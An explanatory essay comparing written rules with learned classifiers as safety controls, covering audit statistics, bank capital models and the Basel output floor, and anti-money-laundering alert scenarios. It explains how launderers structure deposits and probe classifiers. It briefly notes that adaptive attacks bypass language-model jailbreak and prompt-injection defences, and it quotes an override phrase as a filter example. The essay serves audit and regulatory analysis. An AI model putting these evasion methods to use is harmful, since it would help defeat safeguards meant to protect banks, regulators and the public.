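# Written Rules and Learned Classifiers as Safety Controls: What Auditors and Regulators Can Check

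## Rules, classifiers and what an audit of each examines

A safety control is a device or procedure that detects, limits or stops harmful actions inside a larger system. Banks run controls against money laundering, brokers run them on the orders they send to an exchange, and AI companies run them on users' requests to their models. Regulators require firms to have these controls but seldom operate them, and inspectors or auditors then examine whether the controls work. How much they can check depends a good deal on how the firm built the control.

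A rule-based control applies conditions that people wrote and always gives the same result for the same input. A learned classifier is a model that a developer trained on examples to sort inputs or outputs. It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold, the value at which the control switches from allowing to flagging or blocking. An examiner can read a rule but mostly has to test a classifier, which raises the policy question of whether regulators should require firms to keep written rules in place alongside their classifiers.

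### One control built two ways

Suppose a bank has to flag suspicious cash deposits. Its programmers could write a single rule that flags every cash deposit above $10,000, the threshold in US cash-reporting law. Or its data scientists could label several years of past deposits as laundering or innocent, then train a classifier that gives each new deposit a score between 0 and 1 based on the amount, the branch, the hour, the age of the account and whatever else the bank records.

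An auditor of the written rule first compares it with the law, checking whether the law covers deposits of exactly the threshold amount or only those above it, and whether it counts each deposit separately or adds up everything a customer deposits in a day. These questions are about the text, so the answers apply to every deposit. The auditor then traces some deposits through the bank's systems to see whether the systems apply the rule to all cash deposits and whether flags reach someone who can act on them. Finally, the auditor runs test deposits of $9,999.99, $10,000.00 and $10,000.01. Because the code makes only one comparison, these three tests show how it treats every other amount.

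The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of US public companies. Its standard for examining those companies' financial-reporting controls, *AS 2201*, allows a strategy called benchmarking for fully automated controls. The auditor tests the control once. In later years the auditor only needs to verify that the control has not changed, as long as the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective. The standard also describes weaknesses in this method. An automated interest calculation depends on its table of rates, and a deposit rule would similarly depend on any list of exempt customers it uses. A control may also rest on an assumption about the business that stops being true. The standard's example is a control designed for files that hold only positive amounts, which fails once negative amounts appear.

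The PCAOB distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation, which matters particularly for written rules. If the deposit rule's threshold were mistyped as $100,000 instead of $10,000, the rule would operate exactly as written but miss most of the deposits it was meant to catch. Anyone who compared the rule with the law would see the mistake immediately.

A classifier has no text that an auditor can compare with the law. It consists of numbers, perhaps millions of them, none of which corresponds to a clause in a statute. So the auditor samples its decisions, measures its errors and tries to defeat it. Suppose the bank takes 100,000 cash deposits a month, of which 200 are laundering, and at a threshold of 0.8 the classifier flags 1,160 deposits, of which 160 are laundering. The other 1,000 flags are false positives, harmless cases that the control flags. The 40 laundering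 deposits it missed are false negatives, harmful cases that the control doesn't flag. Its coverage, the share of harmful cases that it catches, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. With the threshold at 0.6, the classifier might catch 180 but produce 5,000 false positives. The model itself doesn't determine which threshold is right. Someone at the bank chose the one in use, and the auditor can at least ask who did and why.

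In practice, nobody knows the total number of laundering deposits, which the example set at 200. The bank investigates the deposits it flags, but the missed ones look like the rest of the 98,840 unflagged deposits. An auditor who investigated a random sample of 1,000 unflagged deposits would find no laundering about two times in three, even though the classifier was missing a fifth of it. A lack of reported problems is even weaker evidence that the classifier works. The PCAOB does not let an auditor infer that a control is effective because other checks found no errors; the auditor has to test the control directly.

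A bank might offer an auditor a second, simpler model that imitates its classifier, as an explanation of how the classifier works. An auditor who examined only the simpler model would not have examined the classifier itself, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives good reasons to decline the offer. An explanation that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and even one that agrees almost everywhere may use different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

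Auditability is how much an outside examiner can establish about what a control does and will do. The deposit rule is far more auditable than the classifier, but its coverage may still be very poor, since it flags someone who honestly sells a used car and misses any launderer who deals in smaller sums.

### Evasion and audit gaming

Evasion is a form of gaming in which the people a control screens change their behaviour to pass it. A man with $18,000 in cash makes two deposits of $9,000, and the rule flags neither. The classifier has no published threshold for him to stay under, but he can probe it by depositing modest amounts at several branches, noting which deposits lead to questions from the bank, and repeating the pattern that led to none.

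In audit gaming, the audited firm makes a control look better to the examiner than it is in use. The bank could run its classifier at a threshold of 0.6 during the audit and return to 0.8 afterwards, because the 5,000 false alarms a month at 0.6 exhaust its investigators. It could also train the classifier on the auditor's test cases. A written rule gives the bank fewer ways to do this, though it could still record some cash deposits under another transaction type so that the rule is not applied to them. Audit gaming does not require any wrongdoing by depositors, and a bank that is candid with its auditors may still face evasion by depositors every day.

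People who confuse evading a control with gaming an audit tend to go wrong about secrecy. A bank may slow evasion by keeping the details of a control from its depositors, but keeping them from the auditor only makes audit gaming easier, and a confidential inspection would reveal nothing to depositors. Rudin doubts that secrecy is worth much even against the public. She argues that when people can game a system, its designers probably built it badly. Raising one's credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy, and then the gaming does no harm. That is persuasive when a system measures what matters, but it does not apply to the deposit rule, since two deposits of $9,000 launder as much money as one of $18,000. Where the people under scrutiny are adversaries, publishing the conditions does real harm, and it is hard to judge how much from Rudin's cases, which come mostly from courts,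 hospitals and lending.

### Where the division blurs

Some controls are partly written and partly learned. A legislature may have fixed the amount in the deposit rule, but a bank that sets its own limit will probably use past deposits to choose one that produces about as many flags as its staff can investigate. People wrote the rule's condition, but the bank's limit is a statistical estimate that becomes outdated as prices and habits change. A company may also write a page of plain prose about which requests to refuse and use a large language model (a model trained on text to produce text) to apply it. An auditor can read the page but can only test the model that applies it.

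Learning can also produce a model that people can read. Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS, which searches data for the short list of if-then rules that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With the penalty at 0.01, a further rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. From records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. Anyone can check these conditions, even though the algorithm derived them from data, and the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the same county's data.

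COMPAS is the reverse case. Experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the vendor did not keep it secret. It also takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one error (73% if the errors are independent). With that many inputs, an auditor would still have to check the data people enter even if the vendor published the formula.

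What an auditor can do therefore depends on a control's form, the auditor's access to it, and whether people or an algorithm produced its conditions. Origin matters somewhat because the author of a written rule can explain its purpose, whereas a CORELS rule was selected only because it fitted the data.

Consistency of output distinguishes rules from classifiers less than it seems to. A classifier that nobody retrains will usually give the same score to the same deposit next year, and an auditor could confirm that its file has not changed, much as under benchmarking. But the baseline would then be a set of sampled results rather than a traced piece of logic, and the error rate can rise or fall as customers change, even if the file stays the same.

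### What a clean test establishes

Since so much of a classifier's audit rests on tests, it is worth working out what a test without failures establishes. Let *p* be the probability that the control fails on a single case. The auditor runs *n* independent tests, drawn at random from the cases that the control meets in use. The chance that none of them fails is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

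(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For *n* = 1,000, the bound is 0.3% (0.299% without the approximation). If the classifier catches all 1,000 laundering deposits in an auditor's random sample, a miss rate above 0.3% is hard to believe, because it would have produced at least one miss in more than 95% of such audits. A miss rate of 0.2% is still possible.

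The bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the sample. Suppose the 1,000 clean cases came from the unflagged deposits instead. The failure rate among those deposits is then below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 98,840 is about 297 deposits, more than all the laundering in the example. To measure coverage, an auditor needs a sample of harmful cases, which are hard to find.

Government auditors use this arithmetic. The *Financial Audit Manual* of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) gives sample sizes for showing that people depart from a prescribed control in no more than 5% of cases. If the auditor finds no departures, 45 items are enough for 90% confidence and 58 for 95%, compared with 60 for 95% under the rule of three. The manual requires random selection, or systematic selection where appropriate. A tolerance of 5% may do for invoices that lack an approving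 signature, the manual's example of a departure, but it would be a poor standard for a control where one miss is a disaster. Stricter standards quickly require many more tests. An auditor needs three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a million.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, draw the general lesson from safety engineering that testing alone cannot give assurance against rare failures. A system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about even odds of running for another *n*. This follows, for example, if we assume that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing begins. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability of *n* more is then (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half when *n* is 1,000.

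The calculation also assumes that the auditor sees every test. A control that fails in 5% of cases has about one chance in ten of passing a 45-item test with no failures. If the firm runs ten such tests in private and hands over the best one, it has about a 65% chance of having a test with no failures to show. GAO guards against a milder version of this problem by not allowing auditors who find too many failures to simply add items to the sample and look up the larger size in the same table.

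The bound does not hold against an attacker who adapts. The derivation multiplies (1 − *p*) by itself because each test is a fresh random draw, but an attacker does not draw at random. If the classifier fails on one deposit pattern in 100,000, a thousand random tests have a 99% chance of finding no failures, and the auditor will then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. A launderer with a program that tries 100,000 random patterns has a 63% chance of finding one that gets past the classifier, and a cleverer search would need fewer tries. He then uses only that pattern, so the failure rate on his deposits is 100%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar failures in language models, where stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model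 will read).

For this reason auditors also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. A failed attack shows that these attackers did not get through with the time and methods they had, but it does not provide a failure rate. There are also formal limits on what an audit can establish about a firm that adapts to it.

Attackers can get around a written rule even faster than a classifier, and the launderer who made two deposits of $9,000 needed no program to do it. But an auditor could have foreseen his method, because anyone who reads the rule knows that it passes all deposits of $10,000 or less and no others. The auditor can then ask the bank for a second rule that adds up a customer's deposits over a week. With a classifier, the attacker may be the first person to learn which inputs it wrongly passes.

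### Three positions on what regulators should require

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a model that people can read performs equally well. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin's weaker alternative would require firms that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

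*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer, who would have to show that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely if ever pass. Whether that holds depends largely on how often readable models are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and the gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Bank deposits are data of this kind, but the free text that people send to a chatbot is not. Rudin thinks some readability is possible even in computer vision, where deep learning has large advantages, but her case there is more of a research programme.

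In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to set bright-line rules in advance. They would have regulators oversee how each firm manages risk. The firm would have to identify its own risks, adopt procedures against them, monitor the outcome and keep revising, under some form of audit.

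Coglianese and Crum give a ban on racial variables as an example of a bright-line rule that fails, because a model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. They propose management-based regulation rather than regulation by results, because they think the harmful outputs of AI are often too many, too hard to define or too hard to monitor for an outside regulator to set targets. They make an exception for narrow products such as an AI-assisted braking system, which regulators can test in the same way as any other brakes. As evidence for management-based regulation, they cite lower toxic emissions in US states that required pollution-prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning rules. An outsider could count both of those outcomes, but not the money laundering that a classifier misses. A firm using such a classifier can therefore more easily do what Coglianese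 and Crum warn of and "go through the motions", producing plans that satisfy the auditor but change little.

They object to rules that the regulator writes. They expect firms to install fixed limits of their own, and they accept a few targeted legal ones, such as a duty to program a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm himself. Their view is therefore compatible with a law that requires a firm to have a readable control but lets the firm set the control's conditions.

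Two specialists in safety-critical systems, Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, ask for something close to that law. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while they run, using conventional software of proven reliability where possible. They tell policymakers to "mandate architectural resilience", by which they mean external monitoring, diverse components, partitions between them and mechanisms that fail safe.

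Security engineers have reached a similar view from experience with prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tells developers to rely more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what a system can do. He does not call for legislation. He is also wary of one kind of written rule, the list of forbidden phrases. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" is easy to read but nearly useless, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. He favours rules that govern actions. For example, when a language model reads an email from a stranger, it should lose access to any tool the stranger would not be allowed to use. That limit holds however the email is worded.

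A written rule requires an action to forbid. If the harm lies in the text of an answer, as with instructions for making a biological weapon, the only comparable rule would be to give no answer, and something would first have to recognise the request. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the outside check on a system built around a language model will probably need to use AI too.

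## Bank capital: a fixed formula as a floor under banks' own models

For years, bank regulators in many countries have required a public formula alongside banks' private models. The models estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and the estimates help determine how much capital the bank must have. Because a lower estimate saves the bank money, bank capital regulation is a good place to look for audit gaming.

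A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that funds €100 million of loans partly with €8 million of shareholders' money can lose €8 million before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, an unregulated bank tends to operate with too little capital. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

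### Risk weights from a table and from a model

A bank's minimum capital is a share of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate them, the bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. If the minimum is 8%, the bank needs €8 of capital for a €100 loan with a weight of 100% and €4 for one with a weight of 50%.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, introduced this system in 1988. Its first accord, Basel I, had five weights between 0 and 100%. An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100%, regardless of the company's financial health. The accord was 30 pages long, and an examiner could check a bank's total by hand.

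Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks choose between a standardised approach and an internal-ratings approach. The standardised approach kept fixed weights, including 100% for loans to companies without a credit rating. Under the internal-ratings approach, a bank uses its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year. A typical model is a regression of past defaults on accounting ratios, sometimes with a judgement about the company's management. In the simpler version, the regulator supplies the other inputs, while in the advanced version the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

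The formula that turns a PD into a capital requirement is public. Before two adjustments, the requirement per euro of loan is

*K* = *LGD* × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(*PD*) + √*R* × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*].

*LGD* is the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *R* measures how closely companies' fortunes move together, and the Committee sets it between 0.12 and 0.24, depending on the PD. The Φ(…) term is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For a PD of 0.38%, that share is about 8.3%. With the regulator's standard *LGD* of 45%, the loss beyond what the bank expects in a normal year is 0.45 × (8.3% − 0.38%), or roughly 3.6% of the loans. Adjustments for the loans' maturity and a scaling factor raise this to 5.19%, which corresponds to a risk weight of 65%.

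An examiner can check every step of this calculation except the PD. A small cut in the PD saves the most capital for the safest borrowers, because the curve is steepest there. For example, lowering a PD from 0.49% to 0.38% reduces the risk weight from 73% to 65%.

### Banks' estimates against actual defaults

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with what happened to the borrowers, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had chosen the internal-ratings approach. The supervisor had to approve the model for each portfolio before a bank could switch it, so for several years the same bank had some portfolios under the new approach and others still waiting. It reported PDs for both, but only the PDs in approved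 portfolios affected its capital requirements.

This allowed an unusually clean comparison, because a company that defaults on one loan normally defaults on all of them, so two banks lending to the same company should report about the same PD. But for the same company in the same year, PDs that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than PDs that did not. If the median PD of 0.38% was too low by that much, the correct figure was 0.49 to 0.54%, and the bank should have had capital of 5.85 to 6.09% of the loan instead of 5.19%.

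Actual defaults support the same conclusion. In each of the five years, borrowers in approved portfolios defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. In portfolios still waiting for approval, the estimates were accurate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, so a recession, which could explain one or two years of underestimates, probably does not explain all five. The gap in approved portfolios was widest among the loans that banks rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average estimate was 0.06% and the default rate was 0.53%. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76%, with €24.4 billion of that coming from this group.

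The 76% is a rough figure because it covers only the unsecured part of the loans and depends on the default rates of five particular years. Sorting loans by a noisy estimate would also produce some of the gap in the lowest group, since loans land there partly because banks underestimated their risk. Sorting can't be the whole explanation, because even the group with the highest PDs defaulted about 1.2 times as often as the banks had reported.

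Behn and his colleagues think the banks knew their PDs were too low, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they reported as lower, even among loans to the same company. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also reported lower PDs. The higher interest seems to count against an innocent explanation, which is that the bank with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the loan, so PDs on new loans are too low without any bank deliberately lowering them. An optimistic bank would presumably charge less interest.

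The underestimates were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. PDs did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Supervisors would have noticed such a fall. The researchers do not allege fraud. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that would not show up on a company's balance sheet.

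The models had this bias even though supervisors had examined them. Banks had to show that they had used a model internally for three years, and then had to validate it annually. The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safe to risky, but a model can rank borrowers well while all its PDs are too low. Among 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 0.38% implies 3.8 defaults a year and a PD of 0.49% implies 4.9, a difference that an annual check of a single portfolio could not distinguish from chance. The researchers could see the pattern because they pooled data from 45 banks and had worked out the interest rates, which supervisors did not observe. If the bias came from the inputs people gave the model, being able to read the model would not have helped auditors much either.

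In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the PDs that fifteen banks reported between 2010 and 2013 on 14,870 large loans shared by several banks. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median estimate for each loan, and another's were 69% above. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower reported PDs 0.07 points lower on average, and the relationship also held for the same bank over time. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to challenge an estimate. The difference in PDs between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third.

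This design shows whether a bank's estimates are biased relative to other banks', but not which bank was right. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large US banks disagreed widely about the same loans, but only a few of them set PDs consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace such disagreement partly to incentives, but also to honest causes such as private information and differences between credit models. The German study is the stronger evidence of understatement because it compares banks' estimates with defaults. The US study mainly adds evidence that the pressure to understate grows as a bank runs short of capital.

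### The output floor

The Basel Committee could have abolished internal models after the financial crisis of 2008. In the final part of its Basel III reforms, which the Basel Committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) introduced, it kept them but limited what they can save. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models (*M*) and again with the standardised weights (*S*). The figure that counts is

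max(*M*, 0.725 × *S*).

Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion, unsecured, to unrated companies. For simplicity, this example uses the Basel II weights above. The standardised figure is €10 billion, so the floor is €7.25 billion. If the bank estimates every PD at 0.38%, its modelled figure is €6.5 billion. The floor is higher, so it applies, and at 8% the bank needs €580 million of capital instead of €520 million. Lowering its PD estimates further would not reduce the €580 million.

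Now suppose the bank reports PDs of 0.49%. The modelled figure is €7.3 billion, just above the floor, so the floor has no effect and the bank needs €584 million in capital. If the German error were at the lower end of its range, the floor would have restored nearly all the missing capital.

The floor does less for a bank with a mix of safe and risky loans, because it applies to the total, not to each loan. Suppose half of the €10 billion is in loans like those in the safest German group, with a modelled weight of 24% where actual defaults would justify about 76%. The other half is in risky loans with a correct weight of 125%. The modelled total is €1.2 billion plus €6.25 billion, or €7.45 billion, so the floor does not bind. Correct default probabilities would have given €10.05 billion. The bank is €208 million short of capital but passes both calculations.

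A binding floor doesn't prove that a bank understated its risk either, since a bank whose borrowers really are safe will also hit it. The floor would bind for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021, according to Basel Committee figures in *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net. The overall increase in capital requirements looks modest. A later report, *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*, bases that figure on data from 84 large international banks at the end of 2024 and counts all the final reforms together.

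### The EU, the UK and the US in late 2026

The EU adopted the 72.5% floor in a regulation published in June 2024, according to ISLA's *Basel III*. The regulation sets the floor at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it reaches 72.5% in 2030. EY's *Output floor* notes that the floor applies mainly to a banking group as a whole, not to each subsidiary.

A temporary clause in the EU regulation makes the formula less independent of the models. Until the end of 2032, banks may calculate the floor with a weight of 65% instead of 100% for unrated companies whose PD they themselves estimate at 0.5% or less. For the bank that reported PDs of 0.38%, this would lower the floor from €7.25 billion to about €4.7 billion, well below its modelled figure. Because the floor would then depend on the bank's own PD estimates, it would not protect against an understated PD.

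In the UK, the floor takes effect on 1 January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, as PillarIQ's *Basel 3.1* sets out.

The US is going further. Its largest banks now calculate their capital ratios twice, once with standardised weights and once with internal models, and must meet the minimum both times, so the standardised figure is in effect a floor of 100%. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a single calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). It would largely standardise the weights (Covington, *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms*, 2026). Banks' credit models would then no longer affect the requirement, so they would not need a floor, although banks could still use models for trading risks. The rule was not yet final in early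 December 2026, and the Federal Reserve's board had scheduled its vote for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

Replacing models with a formula does not by itself make a requirement stricter. The March proposal would lower banks' requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%, the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). A formula can also be complex and inaccurate. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* quotes Travis Hill, the head of one of the three agencies, who doubts that regulators can accurately measure operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and system failures) through "a complex, standardized formula".

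### How simple should the rule be?

Kwak (2012) summarises a long-running argument over financial rules. One side holds that simple rules are easier to monitor and harder to game, and the other that a complicated world needs complicated rules. The best-known case for simplicity is *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations of motion. Haldane and Madouros argue that bank regulators should likewise prefer a few robust measures.

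Their argument is partly statistical. A large bank may estimate thousands of parameters in its credit models from 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of crisis and recovery. A model with so many parameters will fit accidents of the past as well as lasting patterns. They cite a similar result in investment, where splitting money equally among assets beats a portfolio optimised on past returns unless the investor has more than 3,000 months of data.

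Haldane and Madouros then tested two capital measures on about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, these 37 banks had risk-weighted capital ratios that did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios, which divide capital by unweighted total assets, were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

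The risk-weighted ratios from before the crisis probably reflected mostly Basel I's fixed weights, because banks began using Basel II's credit models only from 2007. If so, the test is at least as much evidence against coarse risk weights, the predecessors of those used to calculate the output floor, as against banks' models. The officials, however, present the result as evidence against complex modelling.

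The result also reversed in a second sample of 8,500 mostly small US banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be easier to model. They also suggest that US banks may have chosen riskier assets because they already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which ignores risk. This would weaken their case, since the leverage ratio may have predicted failure well among the global banks partly because many of them did not yet have to meet one.

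Basel I had this weakness throughout. A loan to a weak company required the same capital as a loan to a sound one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan. The accord also required no capital against unused credit lines of up to a year, and banks sold 364-day lines to avoid the requirement. Replacing the table with outside credit ratings does not solve the problem. Santos and two co-authors (2018) found that among loans with the same rating, banks with less capital chose those most likely to lose value when the whole economy does badly.

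Banks can also game a simple, public ratio by shrinking their balance sheets just before the reporting date. A bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If it lets €20 billion of short-term loans mature without renewing them and uses the money to repay its own borrowing, it reports 5%, and it can rebuild the lending a few days later. Haldane and Madouros recount that US authorities began demanding banks' reports on surprise dates in 1869 to prevent such window-dressing. Requiring a daily average would have a similar effect.

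The output floor brings back some of Basel I's insensitivity to risk. The bank in the earlier example, with PDs of 0.38%, a modelled figure of €6.5 billion and a floor of €7.25 billion, could replace €1.5 billion of its loans with riskier ones that have a modelled weight of 115%. The standardised figure would not change, the modelled figure would rise to €7.25 billion, and the bank would earn more interest without needing more capital. Any further swap would raise the requirement, because the model would then be the stricter of the two calculations. The case for requiring both is that the formula limits how much a bank can save by understating PDs, while the model limits how much risk it can add inside one of the formula's categories.

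Haldane suggested simpler standardised weights and putting the leverage ratio on an equal footing with risk-weighted ratios, as the Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee paper by Andy Haldane* summarises. These proposals did not amount to a single simple rule. In an interview with Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, he made clear that he was offering banks simpler rules in exchange for structural reform.

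### Measuring risk is not detecting misuse

A capital formula measures risk and does not detect misuse. It doesn't have to identify which loan will fail, because the same capital absorbs a loss on any of them. A control against money laundering or dangerous chatbot requests, however, has to identify the particular deposit or request, and no reserve can compensate for the ones it misses.

The floor also depends on both calculations using the same unit. Each produces an amount of risk-weighted assets, so a regulator can require the total a bank uses to be at least 72.5% of the formula's total. A written rule about deposits and a classifier's score have no common unit, so a regulator can't set a floor for one as a percentage of the other. The nearest equivalent would be to act on every case that either control flags, which raises coverage but adds the rule's false positives to the classifier's.

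Defaults are also visible, so Behn and his colleagues could compare banks' estimates with what borrowers later did, whereas most of the laundering that a bank misses never comes to light. The gaming in this case came almost entirely from the banks rather than their borrowers, since reading the Basel tables doesn't help a company default.

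## Money-laundering alerts: written scenarios and machine learning

Large US banks look for possible money laundering with software that checks customers' transactions against written rules, which bankers call detection scenarios. One scenario at TD Bank, for example, flagged any personal account that received at least two wires or transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days.

*United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the US Department of Justice's charging document against that bank, describes the alert process. When a customer's transactions meet a scenario's conditions, the software generates an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau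 that enforces the main US law against money laundering. The alert doesn't stop the payment, which has usually already gone through.

Banks also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. To do this, a bank only has to add up the cash correctly and record who made the transaction, whereas a suspicious activity report requires judgement. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which penalised TD Bank, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when transactions total at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect that the money is linked to crime, that the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose, or that the customer arranged them to avoid a cash report.

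### Structuring

Structuring means splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting line. Suppose a launderer has $45,000. The bank has to add up his cash deposits each day, so five deposits of $9,000 on Monday would trigger a cash report. He instead deposits $9,000 each day from Monday to Friday, and the bank files no cash report.

The bank could catch him with a scenario that generates an alert when an account receives two or more cash deposits of $5,000 to $10,000 each within seven days, totalling more than $10,000. His second deposit brings the total to $18,000 and triggers an alert on Tuesday.

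If he learns or guesses the scenario's lower limit, he can deposit $4,900 a day for nine business days and the last $900 on the tenth. The bank could reduce the limit to $2,000, but then he could deposit $1,900 a day and finish in 24 business days. Each reduction slows him down but also adds alerts on restaurants and shops that deposit $2,500 of legitimate takings every evening. He could also give $9,000 to each of four friends and keep $9,000 himself, so that five accounts receive one deposit each. Changing the limit would not catch this pattern, because the scenario counts deposits per account. The bank would need another scenario for later activity, such as five accounts sending money to the same place.

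A published threshold does help the bank in one way. Honest customers have little reason to make a string of deposits just below $10,000, so people who avoid the threshold leave a recognisable pattern, and the law treats the avoidance itself as grounds for a report. The government can also lower the threshold. Along parts of the border with Mexico, FinCEN requires money services businesses such as cheque cashers to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Someone with $45,000 would need at least 46 transactions to stay below that threshold. But the order now covers only certain zip codes in Texas and New Mexico, so that person could also avoid it by using a business outside them.

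Scenarios are less public than the $10,000 reporting threshold, but a launderer can probe them. In September 2026 US regulators confirmed that a bank may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that a restriction may relate to suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that it filed a suspicious activity report. Such questions and explanations are fairer to honest customers but make probing easier.

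### Why most alerts are false

Let *b* be the share of accounts that launder money, *s* the share of those accounts that a control catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 100 are used to launder money in a given month. Its control flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. The bank gets 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. If an analyst needs half an hour to review each alert, the bank needs more than 30 full-time analysts to review the month's alerts.

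Raising the catch rate barely increases the share of alerts that are correct. With *s* at 100%, only 100 of 10,099 alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct at the original catch rate, the control could flag only about one honest account in 11,000. Most alerts are wrong because laundering is rare, so the same arithmetic applies to learned classifiers and written scenarios. A classifier helps only if it separates laundering accounts from honest ones better than the scenario does.

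The bank pays for every false alert but seldom learns of a miss, so it has a constant reason to raise its thresholds.

### New York's requirement

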